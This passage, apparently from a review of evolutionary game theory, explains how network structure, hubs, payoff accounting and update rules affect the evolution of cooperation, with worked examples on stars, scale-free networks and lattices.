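Selection can favour producers even when production makes the population poorer. If b is only 0.1, universal production reduces total wealth by 450, but under pairwise comparison, producers on this star are still more likely to take over from non-producers than the reverse. A lone producer on a leaf earns −1 and the non-producing hub earns 0.1. This gap is small enough that the hub may well copy the leaf by chance. When a lone non-producer is on a leaf, the hub earns almost 49 and is much less likely to copy it.

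McAvoy and colleagues found some uneven networks on which pairwise comparison favours producers of all three kinds of goods, so the rule's failure under weak selection does not extend to every uneven network.

Redistribution can protect the leaves, but it raises the threshold. If producers put a fraction θ of the benefit into a pool that the whole population shares equally, the threshold rises by a factor of 1/(1 − θ). On a star of 100 players with b = 2 and c = 1, the leaves stop losing only when about half the benefit goes into the pool, which doubles the threshold.

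### Computational limits

Exact theory is much more demanding than simulation because it needs an equation for each pair of players, which means 499,500 equations for a network of 1,000. Allen and colleagues used an approximate method to solve a case of this size in 12 seconds on a 2011 laptop. Their largest network, of ties among 5,253 people in the Framingham Heart Study, took about 3.5 hours on a computer with 256 gigabytes of memory. The threshold for that network was 7.96, compared with an average of 6.5 neighbours.

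In their 2026 review, Wang and colleagues put the largest population solved exactly in the literature at about 5,000. They contrast this with simulations of 160,000 players on 400 × 400 lattices, which run easily on a laptop. Their estimate that laptops run out of memory for exact solutions at about 1,000 players seems too low, since Allen and colleagues solved networks of 2,000 on a laptop. The size limit matters little for regular networks, where a formula replaces the equations.

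The calculation is harder for more complicated games. The meeting times of two walks are enough for the donation game, but Zhang and colleagues needed those of three walks to find when a single cooperator does better than chance in an arbitrary two-player game.

Wang and colleagues also point out that current theory relies on the statistics of small neighbourhoods and overlooks large-scale patterns. An average over players one, two or three steps apart does not describe the drifting colonies of cooperators in lattice simulations, for example.

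Strong selection is a more fundamental obstacle. A network of 100 players has 2¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements of cooperators and defectors, about 10³⁰. Under weak selection, the calculation can replace these with averages over pairs. Ibsen-Jensen, Chatterjee and Nowak showed in 2015 that strong selection probably has no comparable shortcut. Allen and colleagues summarise the result as showing that no algorithm can solve the problem for every network in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size, unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

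*Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* describes the problem more precisely as PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Stars are an exception, so McAvoy and colleagues could calculate the effect of stronger selection on their star of 500 players. When b = 0.1, c = 1 and new strategies appear only rarely, everybody produces up to 64% of the time, even though all 499 leaves are worse off as a result.

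## How well-connected players help cooperation

In 2005 Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco reported simulations in which cooperators did well on scale-free networks at every temptation up to T = 2. These networks contain a few hubs with very many neighbours, while the large majority of players have only two or three. On a square lattice with noisy copying, by contrast, cooperators disappear soon after T passes 1. Under weak selection, though, a player with many neighbours can hinder cooperation. On a star, for example, death-birth replacement never favours cooperators.

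Selection in these simulations is strong. Each player adds up its payoffs from all its neighbours, so a hub can earn far more than other players. Later debate has mostly been about whether adding payoffs is reasonable.

### Three uneven networks

Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts extended the study to many more games in *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations* (2006). They fixed the payoffs for mutual cooperation at 1 and mutual defection at 0, and varied T and S. Each network had 10,000 players with four neighbours on average, and half the players started as cooperators.

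Players update all at once by proportional copying. A player who picks a neighbour with a higher payoff copies it with probability

(payoff gain) / (larger of the two degrees × range of payoffs in one game).

Santos and colleagues ran 100 simulations for each type of network, ten on each of ten networks. In each simulation, they discarded the first 10,000 generations and averaged the share of cooperators over the next 1,000.

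One type of network had random links and a narrow spread of degrees, so few players had far more or far fewer neighbours than average. Another was the Barabási–Albert network, a standard model of scale-free networks. It grows by adding players one at a time, and each newcomer links to existing players with a probability proportional to the number of links they already have. When the average degree is 4, half the players have just two neighbours, and only about 24 in 10,000 have 50 or more. Santos and colleagues made the remaining type by repeatedly swapping the ends of pairs of links in Barabási–Albert networks. This randomised who was linked to whom but kept each player's number of neighbours the same.

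| Network | Prisoner's dilemma (T > 1, S < 0) | Snowdrift game (T > 1, S > 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed | Cooperators die out | Both strategies coexist |
| Narrow spread of degrees | Cooperators survive in some games | Defectors prevail only at high T |
| Randomised scale-free | Cooperators survive in more games | Cooperators prevail at every T |
| Barabási–Albert | Cooperators survive at still lower S | Defectors die out |

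The results barely changed for populations between 100 and 100,000, although chance had more effect in the smallest. Updating players one at a time made no qualitative difference either.

On scale-free networks, a low S harmed cooperators much more than a high T did, because it reduces the income of cooperating hubs. For example, a cooperating hub with 50 neighbours, 25 of them cooperators, earns 25 if S = 0, 12.5 if S = −0.5, and nothing if S = −1. Raising T from 1 to 2 leaves the hub's income unchanged and only raises the most that a defector with four neighbours can earn from 4 to 8. The weak prisoner's dilemma, with S = 0, is therefore an especially favourable game for showing how hubs can help cooperation.

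Ichinose and Sayama (2014), in *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks*, compared it directly with a donation game in which b − c was always 1. Cooperation fell sharply once b rose above 1.1 (b/c = 11). Their test was harsher than Santos and colleagues' because the population started with only defectors, and cooperators appeared through rare random changes of strategy.

### How a hub spreads its strategy

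In the weak prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.5, the same cooperating hub earns 25. A defecting neighbour with four neighbours in all earns at most 4T = 6. If it earns 6 and compares itself with the hub, it copies the hub with probability (25 − 6)/(50 × 1.5), or about 0.25. The hub never copies the defector, because the hub earns more. Each neighbour that switches to cooperation adds 1 to the hub's payoff, so once 35 neighbours cooperate, the same defector would copy the hub with probability 0.39.

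A defecting hub does even better at first. With 25 cooperating neighbours it earns 37.5, and a cooperator beside it who earns 3 copies it with probability 0.46. But each neighbour that switches to defection reduces the hub's income by 1.5. When only one cooperating neighbour remains, the hub earns 1.5, and anyone who earns more can replace it. A cooperating hub, by contrast, strengthens its position when its neighbours copy it.

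A defecting hub can still take a long time to switch to cooperation. If its one remaining cooperating neighbour has few links and earns 3, the hub copies it with a probability of only 0.02 when it picks that neighbour. The hub's own high degree is in the denominator of the copying rule, so small payoff differences have little effect. If the neighbour is another hub, with 40 cooperators among its own 50 neighbours, the probability is 0.51. But the defecting hub picks that neighbour in only one round out of 50, so it takes about 100 rounds on average to switch. It then earns only 1, and its neighbours begin to switch too.

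Direct links between hubs therefore help cooperation, and Barabási–Albert networks have many of them. The oldest players collect the most links as the network grows, and they tend to be linked to one another. Cooperating hubs can support each other much as cooperators do in a block on a lattice. Randomising the links removes this advantage and leaves many long-range links, which make it harder for ordinary players to form compact clusters. According to Santos and colleagues, the differences in degree more than make up for this.

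In *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks*, Szolnoki, Perc and Danku (2007) followed one population at T = 1.5. Its last defecting hub switched to cooperation after about 16,000 rounds. The defectors around it soon switched too, and the share of cooperators rose quickly to a stable level. Measuring a run like this after 10,000 rounds would understate the final level of cooperation.

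The feedback also works under copy-the-best, but less reliably. Tomassini, Luthi and Pestelacci, in *Social Dilemmas and Cooperation in Complex Networks* (2006), ran this rule on Barabási–Albert networks with T = 1.8. When all players updated at once, cooperation collapsed early in about a fifth of the runs and never recovered. One-at-a-time updating produced more cooperation and smaller fluctuations, the opposite of its effect on Nowak and May's lattice at high T. If a defecting hub is surrounded by cooperators, simultaneous updating turns them all into defectors in one round, and defection may spread from there. When players update one at a time, the first few to defect reduce the hub's payoff, so the rest have less reason to copy it.

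Cooperation that depends on hubs can also break down when hubs defect. Tomassini and colleagues waited until cooperation had settled and then made one to five cooperating hubs defect. In about a sixth of the prisoner's dilemma runs with proportional copying, the population did not return to its earlier state within 6,000 rounds. Switching a few randomly chosen players had no lasting effect.

### Averaging the payoffs

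Dividing each player's total payoff by its number of neighbours removes a hub's advantage. The cooperating hub with 25 cooperators among its 50 neighbours now earns 0.5, while a defector with two cooperators among its four neighbours earns 0.75, down from a total of 3. If the hub compares itself with this defector, it switches to defection with probability 0.17. Even if all its neighbours cooperate, the hub earns only 1, while a defector whose neighbours all cooperate earns 1.5.

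With averaged payoffs, Tomassini and colleagues found about as much cooperation on scale-free networks as on regular and random ones. Szolnoki and colleagues studied the cases in between by giving each player

α × total payoff + (1 − α) × average payoff.

At α = 1, cooperators dominated for all T between 1 and 2. Their share fell steadily as α decreased, and at α = 0 they nearly disappeared once T was above 1.2.

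At T = 1.5, most hubs cooperated even when α was close to zero, while players with few neighbours had turned to defection at much higher values of α. In the example, α = 0.1 gives the hub 2.95 and the defector 0.98, so a small weight on total payoffs keeps the hub well ahead. But hubs changed strategy far more often at low α. Szolnoki and colleagues conclude that cooperators could still take over hubs but could not hold them long enough to spread cooperation to their neighbours. Strategies passed mainly from hubs to less connected players at every positive α, and the direction reversed abruptly only when payoffs were fully averaged.

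### Paying for each tie

Even a small cost for each interaction can have much the same effect as averaging payoffs. Masuda, in *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation* (2007), subtracted a cost h from every payoff, whatever the two players did, to represent the effort of maintaining a relationship. The cost makes no difference on a regular network, because everyone loses the same total and only differences in payoff affect copying. On an uneven network, a player with k neighbours loses hk.

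If h = 0.3 in the example with T = 1.5, the hub's total falls from 25 to 10 and the defector's from 3 to 1.8. If h = 0.6, the hub earns −5 and the defector 0.6. The hub's many links are now a disadvantage, because each extra neighbour lowers its total on average.

Masuda compared Barabási–Albert networks of 5,000 players, with eight neighbours on average, with random networks in which everybody had exactly eight.

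| Cost h | Effect of the scale-free network |
|---|---|
| Below 0.24 | More cooperation, as in the earlier simulations |
| 0.3 | More cooperation only up to T = 1.4 |
| 0.6 | More cooperation only up to T = 1.1 |
| 1 | No advantage |
| 2 or more | Initial strategies persist for a very long time |

At T = 1.5, players with more neighbours earned more when h was below 0.24 and less when it was higher. The hub in the example loses money only when h is above 0.5, because half its neighbours cooperate. The limit in the simulations is probably lower because cooperation usually drops in the first rounds, so hubs have fewer cooperating neighbours by the time their income matters most.

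At very high costs, players with few neighbours lose the least and rarely copy others. Some kept their initial strategies for more than 300,000 generations. About half the population therefore still cooperated after 5,000 generations regardless of T, but Masuda considers this a temporary effect of the starting conditions. He found the same three regimes in the donation game and the snowdrift game, although costs reduced cooperation less in the snowdrift game.

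Tomassini and colleagues had noticed the same problem. Adding a constant to every payoff does not change the dynamics of the replicator equation, but on an uneven network where players sum their payoffs across neighbours, it gives each player a bonus proportional to its number of neighbours. Subtracting 1 from every payoff made cooperation fall, while adding 5 made the outcome unpredictable, with high cooperation in some runs and mass defection in others. Setting the payoff for mutual defection to zero is therefore harmless on a lattice but can affect the outcome on a scale-free network.

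### When each assumption is reasonable

Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2013), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogeneous Structures*, object to averaging payoffs for a different reason. Averaging in effect makes players in different positions play different games, whereas when payoffs are added, everybody plays the same game and some play it more often.

Suppose a star has 50 leaves, with b = 3 and c = 1. A leaf plays only one game, so cooperating lowers its average payoff by 1 and raises the hub's by only 3/50, or 0.06. When the hub cooperates, its own average falls by 1 and every leaf gains 3. Most players on a star are leaves, so under averaging, most players would lose far more by cooperating than their partner would gain.

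Maciejewski and colleagues calculated the consequences for a large star under weak selection, with a pairwise comparison rule. In terms of the general payoffs, where mutual cooperation gives 1 and mutual defection 0, selection favours cooperators if

T − S < 2 with added payoffs, and T − S < 1/2 with averaged payoffs.

In the donation game, T − S equals (b + c)/(b − c), so the condition for added payoffs becomes b/c > 3. The condition for averaged payoffs never holds, because T − S is above 1 in every prisoner's dilemma.

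McAvoy and colleagues also add payoffs, and their result for a "rich club" agrees with this threshold. A rich club has m central players linked to everybody and outer players linked only to the central ones. If producers help each neighbour separately under pairwise comparison, the threshold for b/c approaches 4m − 1 as the number of outer players grows. The threshold is 3 with one central player, which makes the network a star, and rises to 23 with six, because each outer producer then helps six neighbours instead of one. Hubs can therefore help cooperation even under pairwise comparison, but on a star only if payoffs are added.

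Adding payoffs is reasonable when a player plays a full game with each neighbour, its success depends on its total income or number of offspring, and extra ties take little effort. A programmer who publishes free software does the work once, and each additional user adds almost no work. Hubs have a similar advantage in public goods games where they can spread one contribution over many groups. Averaging is more reasonable when time is limited. A person with 50 friends probably sees each of them less often than a person with four does, and may have no more social contact overall. Tomassini and colleagues add that averaging also roughly captures the cost of keeping up a relationship, although it artificially reduces the effect of differences in degree.

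Blood donation can fit either description, so the network alone does not determine how payoffs should be counted. McAvoy and colleagues point out that a donor might give as much as possible to each person in need, so that the cost rises with the number of recipients, or make one fixed donation for them all to share.

Maciejewski and colleagues also simulated limited time directly. In their model, a randomly chosen player either starts a game with one neighbour or considers copying one. A player's payoffs accumulate until the player copies somebody, then return to zero. Uneven networks supported more cooperation than regular ones when players played few games between copying decisions, but the two gave almost the same results when players played many. One likely reason is that payoffs then become unequal on regular networks too. A player who happens to have played more games has a higher total,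 is less likely to copy a neighbour, and so keeps accumulating payoffs.

The claim that scale-free networks promote cooperation is therefore most likely to hold for interactions that usually have a positive payoff, can be repeated with many partners, and are easy to maintain. Few social relationships meet all these conditions, and experiments with people have not confirmed the effect. The networks are also idealised. Tomassini and colleagues note that real social networks usually have fewer extreme hubs and more triangles than Barabási–Albert networks.

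### Average degree, clustering and links between similar players

Iyer and Killingback (2016), in *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks*, varied several features of a network while using payoffs that give hubs no automatic advantage. When two neighbours are compared, each one's payoff comes from a single game with one of its own neighbours, chosen at random. The players then copy by the Fermi formula with K = 1. The simulations ran the donation game for 10,000 generations on networks of 10,000 players. To compare networks, Iyer and Killingback averaged the long-run share of cooperators over all values of c/b between 0 and 1.

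In this model, uneven degrees reduced cooperation, which was highest on random regular networks and lowest on scale-free ones. Iyer and Killingback suggest that a hub has difficulty sustaining cooperation because it meets a more mixed set of players than others do, and that its defection affects much of the network because it has so many neighbours.

Average degree had the largest effect. Cooperators did well roughly when b/c was above k − 1, where k is the average degree, and this rule fitted regular networks best. Real networks showed the same pattern. Cooperators survived over an appreciable range of costs on a co-authorship network of high-energy physicists and a map of the internet, both with slightly more than five links per node. They did poorly on networks of astrophysicists, who averaged 23 co-authors, and Facebook users, who averaged 48 contacts. Iyer and Killingback did not derive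 the k − 1 threshold, and weak-selection theory gives no threshold for pairwise comparison on regular networks. Their comparisons between networks are more informative than the exact threshold.

Ichinose and Sayama found that raising the average degree of scale-free networks from 4 to 16 reduced cooperation when payoffs were added and increased it when they were averaged, which narrowed the gap between the two methods. In their simulations, cooperators had to invade a population of defectors. If payoffs are added, a new cooperator does better with few defecting neighbours. If they are averaged, having more neighbours makes it more likely that one of them is also a cooperator. Iyer and Killingback got a different result, but they started with half the players cooperating and used the donation game, either of which could explain the difference.

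Assortativity is the tendency of players to link to others with a similar number of neighbours. Iyer and Killingback found more cooperation on scale-free networks with marked assortativity. In their model, payoffs come from single games and players with few neighbours sustain cooperation. Assortativity helps by keeping these players together and away from the hubs. Santos and colleagues also found that links between hubs help, but in their model players add up their payoffs from all their games, and hubs lead and benefit from one another's support.

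Iyer and Killingback found that raising the clustering coefficient from 0 to 0.5 had almost no effect on cooperation. Their explanation is that extra triangles within a group leave fewer links between groups, much as in the lattice made up of groups of four.

Kleineberg (2017), in *Metric clusters in evolutionary games on scale-free networks*, found that when payoffs were added up, the level of cooperation depended on where the cooperators started. He placed players around a circle so that network neighbours were usually close together, and made half of them cooperators in one of three ways: at random, preferentially at the hubs, or all on one side of the circle. At T = 1.5 and S = −0.5, random starts always led to very little cooperation. Starting at the hubs led to high cooperation if the degrees were very uneven, and clustering strengthened the effect. Starting on one side led to lasting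 cooperation if clustering was above about 0.5, the degrees were not too uneven, and the network had more than about 1,000 players.

Real networks showed the same contrast. On a map of the internet, which has very large hubs, cooperation lasted in more games when it started at the hubs. On a network of scientists linked by co-written papers, which has smaller hubs and many triangles, it lasted in more games when it started as one group. A group survives the same way a cluster does on a lattice, but hubs have links all over the network, so adding more hubs to the group exposes it to more defectors.

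## What different network positions do

Most simulation studies report the share of players who cooperate in the long run, but many players can keep switching strategies even when that share is steady. In *Dynamical Organization of Cooperation in Complex Topologies* (2007), Gómez-Gardeñes, Campillo and colleagues simulated the weak prisoner's dilemma on Barabási–Albert scale-free networks and on random networks, both with 4,000 players and four neighbours on average. Players added up their payoffs and updated by proportional copying. The researchers let the share of cooperators settle for at least 5,000 generations, then followed every player for another 10,000 and sorted them into permanent cooperators, permanent defectors and switchers.

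### Permanent cooperators and switchers

A permanent cooperator is never next to a permanent defector. If they were neighbours, one would earn more than the other in any round (barring an exact tie), and the lower earner would have some chance of copying the higher, so one of them would eventually switch. Switchers therefore separate the two groups.

A cooperator stays one permanently only if no defector beside it earns more than it does. A cooperator with six permanently cooperating neighbours earns at least 6, so at T = 1.5 a defector next to it would need at least five cooperating neighbours to earn more.

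At low T, the random networks had more permanent cooperators than the scale-free ones. As T rose, the number of permanent cooperators on random networks collapsed abruptly, and over some range of T nearly everyone switched between cooperating and defecting. The decline on scale-free networks was gradual. Permanent cooperators on scale-free networks always formed one connected core that included the hubs, while those on random networks split into several clusters over a wide range of T. Permanent defectors on scale-free networks stayed in several separate clusters until they filled the network, while on random networks their clusters merged into one before they filled it.

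A single core of cooperators protects its members because few of them are connected to players who switch between cooperating and defecting. Small clusters surrounded by these switchers are much more exposed. Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues also point out that scale-free networks have more short loops, in which cooperators can support one another.

In a follow-up, *Natural selection of cooperation and degree hierarchy in heterogeneous populations* (2008), Gómez-Gardeñes, Poncela and colleagues sorted players on scale-free networks by number of neighbours. Up to T = 1.7, at least 90% of players cooperated permanently. Between 1.7 and 2, that share fell to about 10%, as nearly everyone with up to 11 neighbours began switching strategies. Players with more neighbours began switching too as T rose further, and near T = 2.9 only the largest hubs still cooperated permanently.

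The order follows from the payoffs. If about the same fraction of everyone's neighbours cooperate, a cooperator with k neighbours earns more than a defector with k′ neighbours as long as k is above Tk′. At T = 2, for example, a cooperator with 30 neighbours earns more than a defector with fewer than 15. Among the switchers, those with more neighbours also tended to cooperate more of the time. Above T = 2, a cooperator and a defector together earn more than two cooperators, so the survival of cooperators no longer means that the population is better off.

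The three-way split depends on the copying rule. Under the Fermi formula, players sometimes copy a neighbour who earns less, so nobody's strategy would be strictly permanent.

### Two rival hubs

The same follow-up proved that the split can last forever on a simple network with two hubs. The hubs are not linked to each other, but every player in a middle group is linked to both. One hub starts as a defector. The other starts as a cooperator and has some extra neighbours, all cooperators, who are not linked to the middle group or the defecting hub.

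The defecting hub never switches to cooperating. A cooperator in the middle group earns 1 from the cooperating hub and 1 from each cooperating neighbour inside the group. The defecting hub earns T from each of those neighbours and T from the cooperator, so it always earns more.

The cooperating hub also never switches if it has enough extra neighbours. If nobody in the middle group has more than m neighbours inside it, a defector there earns at most (m + 1)T. The hub earns at least 1 from each extra neighbour, so it earns more than any such defector if it has more than (m + 1)T of them. With m = 0 and T = 1.5, two are enough. Each middle player always earns less than the hub that plays the opposite strategy, so the middle players keep switching.

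If there are very many middle players and none are linked to each other, a fraction 1/(T + 1) of them cooperate on average, or 40% at T = 1.5. The proof holds for any average number of neighbours. The b/c > k rule limits that number, but it applies to weak selection and a different update rule.

The cooperating hub's advantage depends on players adding up their payoffs. If they averaged them, a defector in the middle group would earn 1.5/2 = 0.75, while the hub would earn about 0.4, the fraction of its neighbours who cooperate. The hub could then copy the defector.

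### Starting at the centre or at the leaves

*Social Network Reciprocity as a Phase Transition in Evolutionary Cooperation* (Floría, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, 2008) works out the outcome of every possible starting arrangement on a star under the same copying rule. On a star with one centre and ten leaves, with T = 1.5, if the centre and two leaves start as cooperators, the centre earns 2 and each defecting leaf earns 1.5. The centre never copies a defecting leaf, the defecting leaves gradually copy the centre, and everybody ends up cooperating. If the centre starts as a defector and all ten leaves as cooperators, the centre earns 15 and the leaves earn nothing, so everybody ends up defecting.

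The cooperating centre needs more cooperating leaves if cooperators lose something to defectors. When a cooperator's payoff against a defector is S = −0.5, five leaves must cooperate at the start instead of two. If players average their payoffs, no number of cooperating leaves is enough, because a cooperating centre earns at most 1 and a defecting leaf earns 1.5. A single defector anywhere on the star then leads everyone to defect.

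Floría and colleagues also considered a star with extra links between the leaves. If the centre defects, it defects forever, for the same reason as the defecting hub in the two-hub network. Any cooperator's cooperating neighbours are also the centre's neighbours, and the centre earns more from each of them. A defecting hub that has lost its cooperating neighbours can therefore be converted only by a cooperator that has cooperating neighbours not linked to the hub. On large scale-free networks, another hub can be such a cooperator.

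The starting position also mattered in Kleineberg's simulations on larger networks, where players again added up their payoffs. *Scale-free networks may not necessarily witness cooperation* (2021) similarly concludes that cooperation depends on whether the hubs cooperate, not on how many hubs there are.

### Chances of taking over when payoffs have no effect

Position affects a player's influence even when payoffs don't affect who reproduces. If one player has a new strategy and everybody else has the old one, the new strategy's chance of taking over under death-birth replacement is proportional to that player's number of neighbours.

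Suppose a player with the new strategy, who has k neighbours, is linked to a player with the old one, who has m. In a given step, the old-strategy player dies with probability 1/N, and its new-strategy neighbour then fills the site with probability 1/m. This would give the new strategy a site with m link ends, so its expected gain through this link is 1/N × 1/m × m = 1/N link ends. Its expected loss through the same link is 1/N × 1/k × k, also 1/N. The new strategy's share of all link ends therefore stays constant on average. Since that share must eventually reach one or zero, the chance that it reaches one equals its starting value.

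In a star of 11 players, the centre has ten links and each leaf has one. A player's takeover chance is its share of the twenty link ends, so the centre's is 1/2 and each leaf's is 1/20. Under birth-death replacement, a player with k links counts for 1/k instead of k. The centre then counts for 1/10 and each leaf for 1, out of a total of 10.1, so their chances are 1/101 and 10/101.

| Update rule | New strategy starts at the centre | New strategy starts at a given leaf |
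|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | 1/2 | 1/20 |
| Birth-death | 1/101 | 10/101 |

In a star network with ten leaves, death-birth replacement favours newcomers that start at the centre, because the centre's offspring fill the site whenever a leaf dies, and the centre itself dies only once in eleven steps on average. Birth-death replacement favours newcomers that start at a leaf, because a leaf reproduces in ten steps out of eleven on average, and its offspring always replace the centre. Antal, Redner and Sood found both patterns in *Evolutionary dynamics on degree-heterogeneous graphs*, and showed that they also hold approximately for a newcomer with a fixed reproductive advantage. Maciejewski (2013), in *Reproductive Value in Graph-structured Populations*, linked them to reproductive value, which is an individual's expected share of the distant future population.

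Averaged over all 11 positions, the neutral chance is 1/11 under both rules, so 1/N remains the right benchmark for a newcomer in a random position. Maciejewski argues that the benchmark for a known position should be that position's neutral chance. For example, when three players are in a row under birth-death replacement, a player at either end has a neutral chance of 2/5, or 40%. A cooperator there in the donation game, with b = 3, c = 1 and a selection strength of 0.01, has a chance of 38.7%. This is above 1/3 but below 40%, so selection is working against the cooperator.

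Li, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Heterogeneous Graph*, confirmed the death-birth pattern in simulations on random and scale-free networks. They also found that payoffs had less effect on a cooperator's chance of taking over when degrees were more uneven. Antal and colleagues found a similar result for fitter newcomers, since under death-birth replacement an uneven network behaves like a smaller population, in which chance matters more. The condition Li and colleagues derive for selection to favour cooperators, b/c > average degree, is an approximation that fails on the star, where selection never favours them.

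### Influence without extra links

On a lattice everyone has the same number of neighbours, but some players can still be more influential than others. In *Cooperation enhanced by inhomogeneous activity of teaching for evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma games*, Szolnoki and Szabó reduced the influence of some randomly chosen players. They took the probability, given by the Fermi formula, that another player would copy one of them and multiplied it by a factor w, such as 0.1. Cooperation rose on both the Kagome and the square lattice. On the Kagome lattice, it was highest when about half the players had reduced influence.

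The effect disappeared as the noise K approached zero and was strong at high noise, where the highest T at which cooperators survive no longer fell to 1.

Szolnoki and Szabó then found that making half the players slower to copy others, instead of harder to copy, had almost no effect on cooperation. Weakening randomly chosen links in both directions also had almost no effect. The asymmetry between a player whom others copy and the neighbours who copy that player did help, but they could not find a simple explanation for this.

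Later work compared the influential players to hubs. Perc, Szolnoki and Szabó (2008), in *Restricted connections among distinguished players support cooperation*, gave most players on a square lattice only 1% of the influence of the rest. Like defecting hubs, influential defectors weaken themselves when their neighbours copy them. But a weakened defector switches only if a cooperator can pass its strategy to it. Perc and colleagues therefore let influential players occasionally try to pass their strategy to a distant influential player instead of a neighbour. Players still earned payoffs only from games with their four neighbours.

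With 12% of players influential and 3% of attempts going to distant ones, more than half the population cooperated at every T up to 2. Both numbers had to be small:

- If more than about 14% of players are influential, many of them share neighbours. An influential defector can then keep exploiting people who copy an influential cooperator.
- If too few are influential, defectors among them still lose their neighbours' support, but there are not enough influential cooperators to keep cooperation high overall.
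- If distant contacts are too rare, isolated influential cooperators may die out by chance before they can pass on their strategy. If they are too common, the population behaves more like a well-mixed one.

Studies of scale-free networks disagree about the effect of links between hubs. Santos and colleagues argued that direct links between hubs help cooperation, but according to Perc and colleagues, Rong's group found less cooperation when hubs were mostly linked to one another. On the lattice, cooperation requires some contact between influential players, but too much harms it, and the same may be true of hubs.

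Perc and Szolnoki (2007), in *Social diversity and promotion of cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma game*, instead gave each player on a square lattice a random rank that multiplied its payoffs. When two players met, the lower rank applied to both. Without differences in rank, cooperators died out when the temptation to defect, T, was 1.01. With the most unequal distribution, in which a few players had very high ranks, they survived up to T = 1.34. The gain shrank when players of similar rank sat close together, as it did when too many influential players shared neighbours.

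Influential players can also emerge without anyone choosing them. In the model from *Coevolution of teaching activity promotes cooperation* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2008), a player gains influence each time another player copies it. According to the review *Coevolutionary games* (2009), everyone started with an influence of 0.01, and cooperation was highest when each gain was about 0.07.

The lattice results don't depend on whether players add or average their payoffs, because everyone has four neighbours and averaging only rescales the noise. Unequal influence can restore the advantage that hubs lose when payoffs are averaged. In *Diversity of reproduction rate supports cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma game* (Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó, 2008), cooperators on a scale-free network with averaged payoffs died out above T = 1.09. Reducing the influence of half the players, chosen at random, raised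 the limit to 1.26. When a player's influence was proportional to its number of neighbours, cooperators survived at every T up to 2. So a hub can help cooperation without earning more than other players if they copy it more readily.

### Removing the hubs

Perc (2009), in *Evolution of cooperation on scale-free networks subject to error and attack*, deleted players from Barabási–Albert networks of 5,000 players, where each player's payoffs were added up. Deleting up to 6% of players at random made no noticeable difference to cooperation. Deleting the 150 best-connected players (3%) eliminated 87% of the cooperators at T = 2. The damage was smaller at low T, where cooperators depend less on hubs. In the snowdrift game, removing hubs did little harm when the cost of cooperating was low, but a lot when the cost was close to the benefit.

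Perc attributes the decline to the loss of differences in degree, but also notes that the network breaks into separate pieces once about 2.8% of players have been removed. The simulations do not separate these two effects. He also suggests that the result may help explain why societies give kings and presidents special protection, which is far more than the simulations can support.

Cooperation can collapse even when a network keeps its hubs. *How mutation alters the evolutionary dynamics of cooperation on networks* (2017) examined populations in which players occasionally change strategy at random. Scale-free networks were the most vulnerable to these changes, although without them they had supported the most cooperation when each player's payoffs were summed across its games. Cooperation in these networks depended on a few cooperating hubs, and the random changes introduced defectors.

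## Public goods games in overlapping groups

In the public goods game on a square lattice, each player belongs to five groups of five, one centred on itself and four centred on its neighbours. A cooperator contributes 1 to each group's pool, 5 in total. In most simulations, players add up their earnings from all five groups and update their strategies using the Fermi formula.

### Why a straight border is misleading

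Suppose cooperators fill the left half of the lattice and defectors the right half. A cooperator on the border and the defector facing it find these numbers of contributors in their groups:

| Group centred on | Border cooperator | Facing defector |
|---|---|---|
| The player itself | 4 | 1 |
| The neighbour above | 4 | 1 |
| The neighbour below | 4 | 1 |
| The neighbour to the left | 5 | 4 |
| The neighbour to the right | 1 | 0 |
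| Total | 18 | 7 |

Each contribution is worth r/5 to every member of the group, so the cooperator earns 18r/5 − 5 and the defector earns 7r/5. The cooperator earns more when r exceeds 25/11, or about 2.27. In a well-mixed population, r would have to exceed 5.

Simulations give a much higher threshold. The 2017 review *Statistical physics of human cooperation* reports that at an intermediate strength of selection (K = 0.5 is the usual setting), cooperators survive only if r is above 3.74 and eliminate defectors only if it is above 5.49. *Conditional strategies and the evolution of cooperation in spatial public goods games* (2012) puts the survival threshold at 3.748.

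The gap between 2.27 and 3.74 comes from the shape of the border. At r = 3, cooperators on a straight border earn 5.8 and the defectors facing them earn 4.2. If one of those defectors converts, it earns only 2.2, because it stands in front of the other cooperators. The defectors above and below it then earn 5.4 each, and with K = 0.5 the new cooperator is almost certain to switch back if it compares itself with either of them. If a border cooperator defects by mistake instead, it earns 7.8, while the cooperators above and below it earn 4.6 each and may well copy it.

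In both cases an adjacent cooperator and defector receive the same amount from everyone else's contributions. The cooperator's own contributions return r to itself and 2r/5 to the defector, since the two share two groups. The cooperator therefore earns more only if 3r/5 exceeds its cost of 5, which requires r to be above 25/3, or about 8.33. On a straight border cooperators win because the defectors facing them are further from the other cooperators. Random copying keeps breaking up the border, and each break puts cooperators next to defectors who are at least as close to the other cooperators as they are.

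The same comparison explains why some defectors survive even when r is above 5 and a player earns more by contributing. At r = 5.2, a lone defector among cooperators earns 20.8, while each cooperator beside it earns 18.9. Defecting lowers the defector's own payoff, but it lowers the payoffs of its neighbours by more, and they are the players that might copy it. In a well-mixed population the loss would fall on players in general, so defectors would gain no such advantage. Defection still cannot spread far on the lattice, because each defector in a 2 × 2 block earns 14.6, while the cooperators beside the block earn 15.8. Defectors therefore persist in small clusters until r is high enough that the clusters die out by chance faster than they multiply.

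### Shared groups as hidden links

On this lattice, a player's payoff depends on its four neighbours in the two-player game and on twelve other players in the group game. A player shares two groups with each of its four neighbours, two with each of the four players on the diagonals, and one with each of the four players two steps away in a straight line. A diagonal player's contributions therefore affect the player's payoff as much as a neighbour's do, although diagonal players have no direct link and cannot copy each other.

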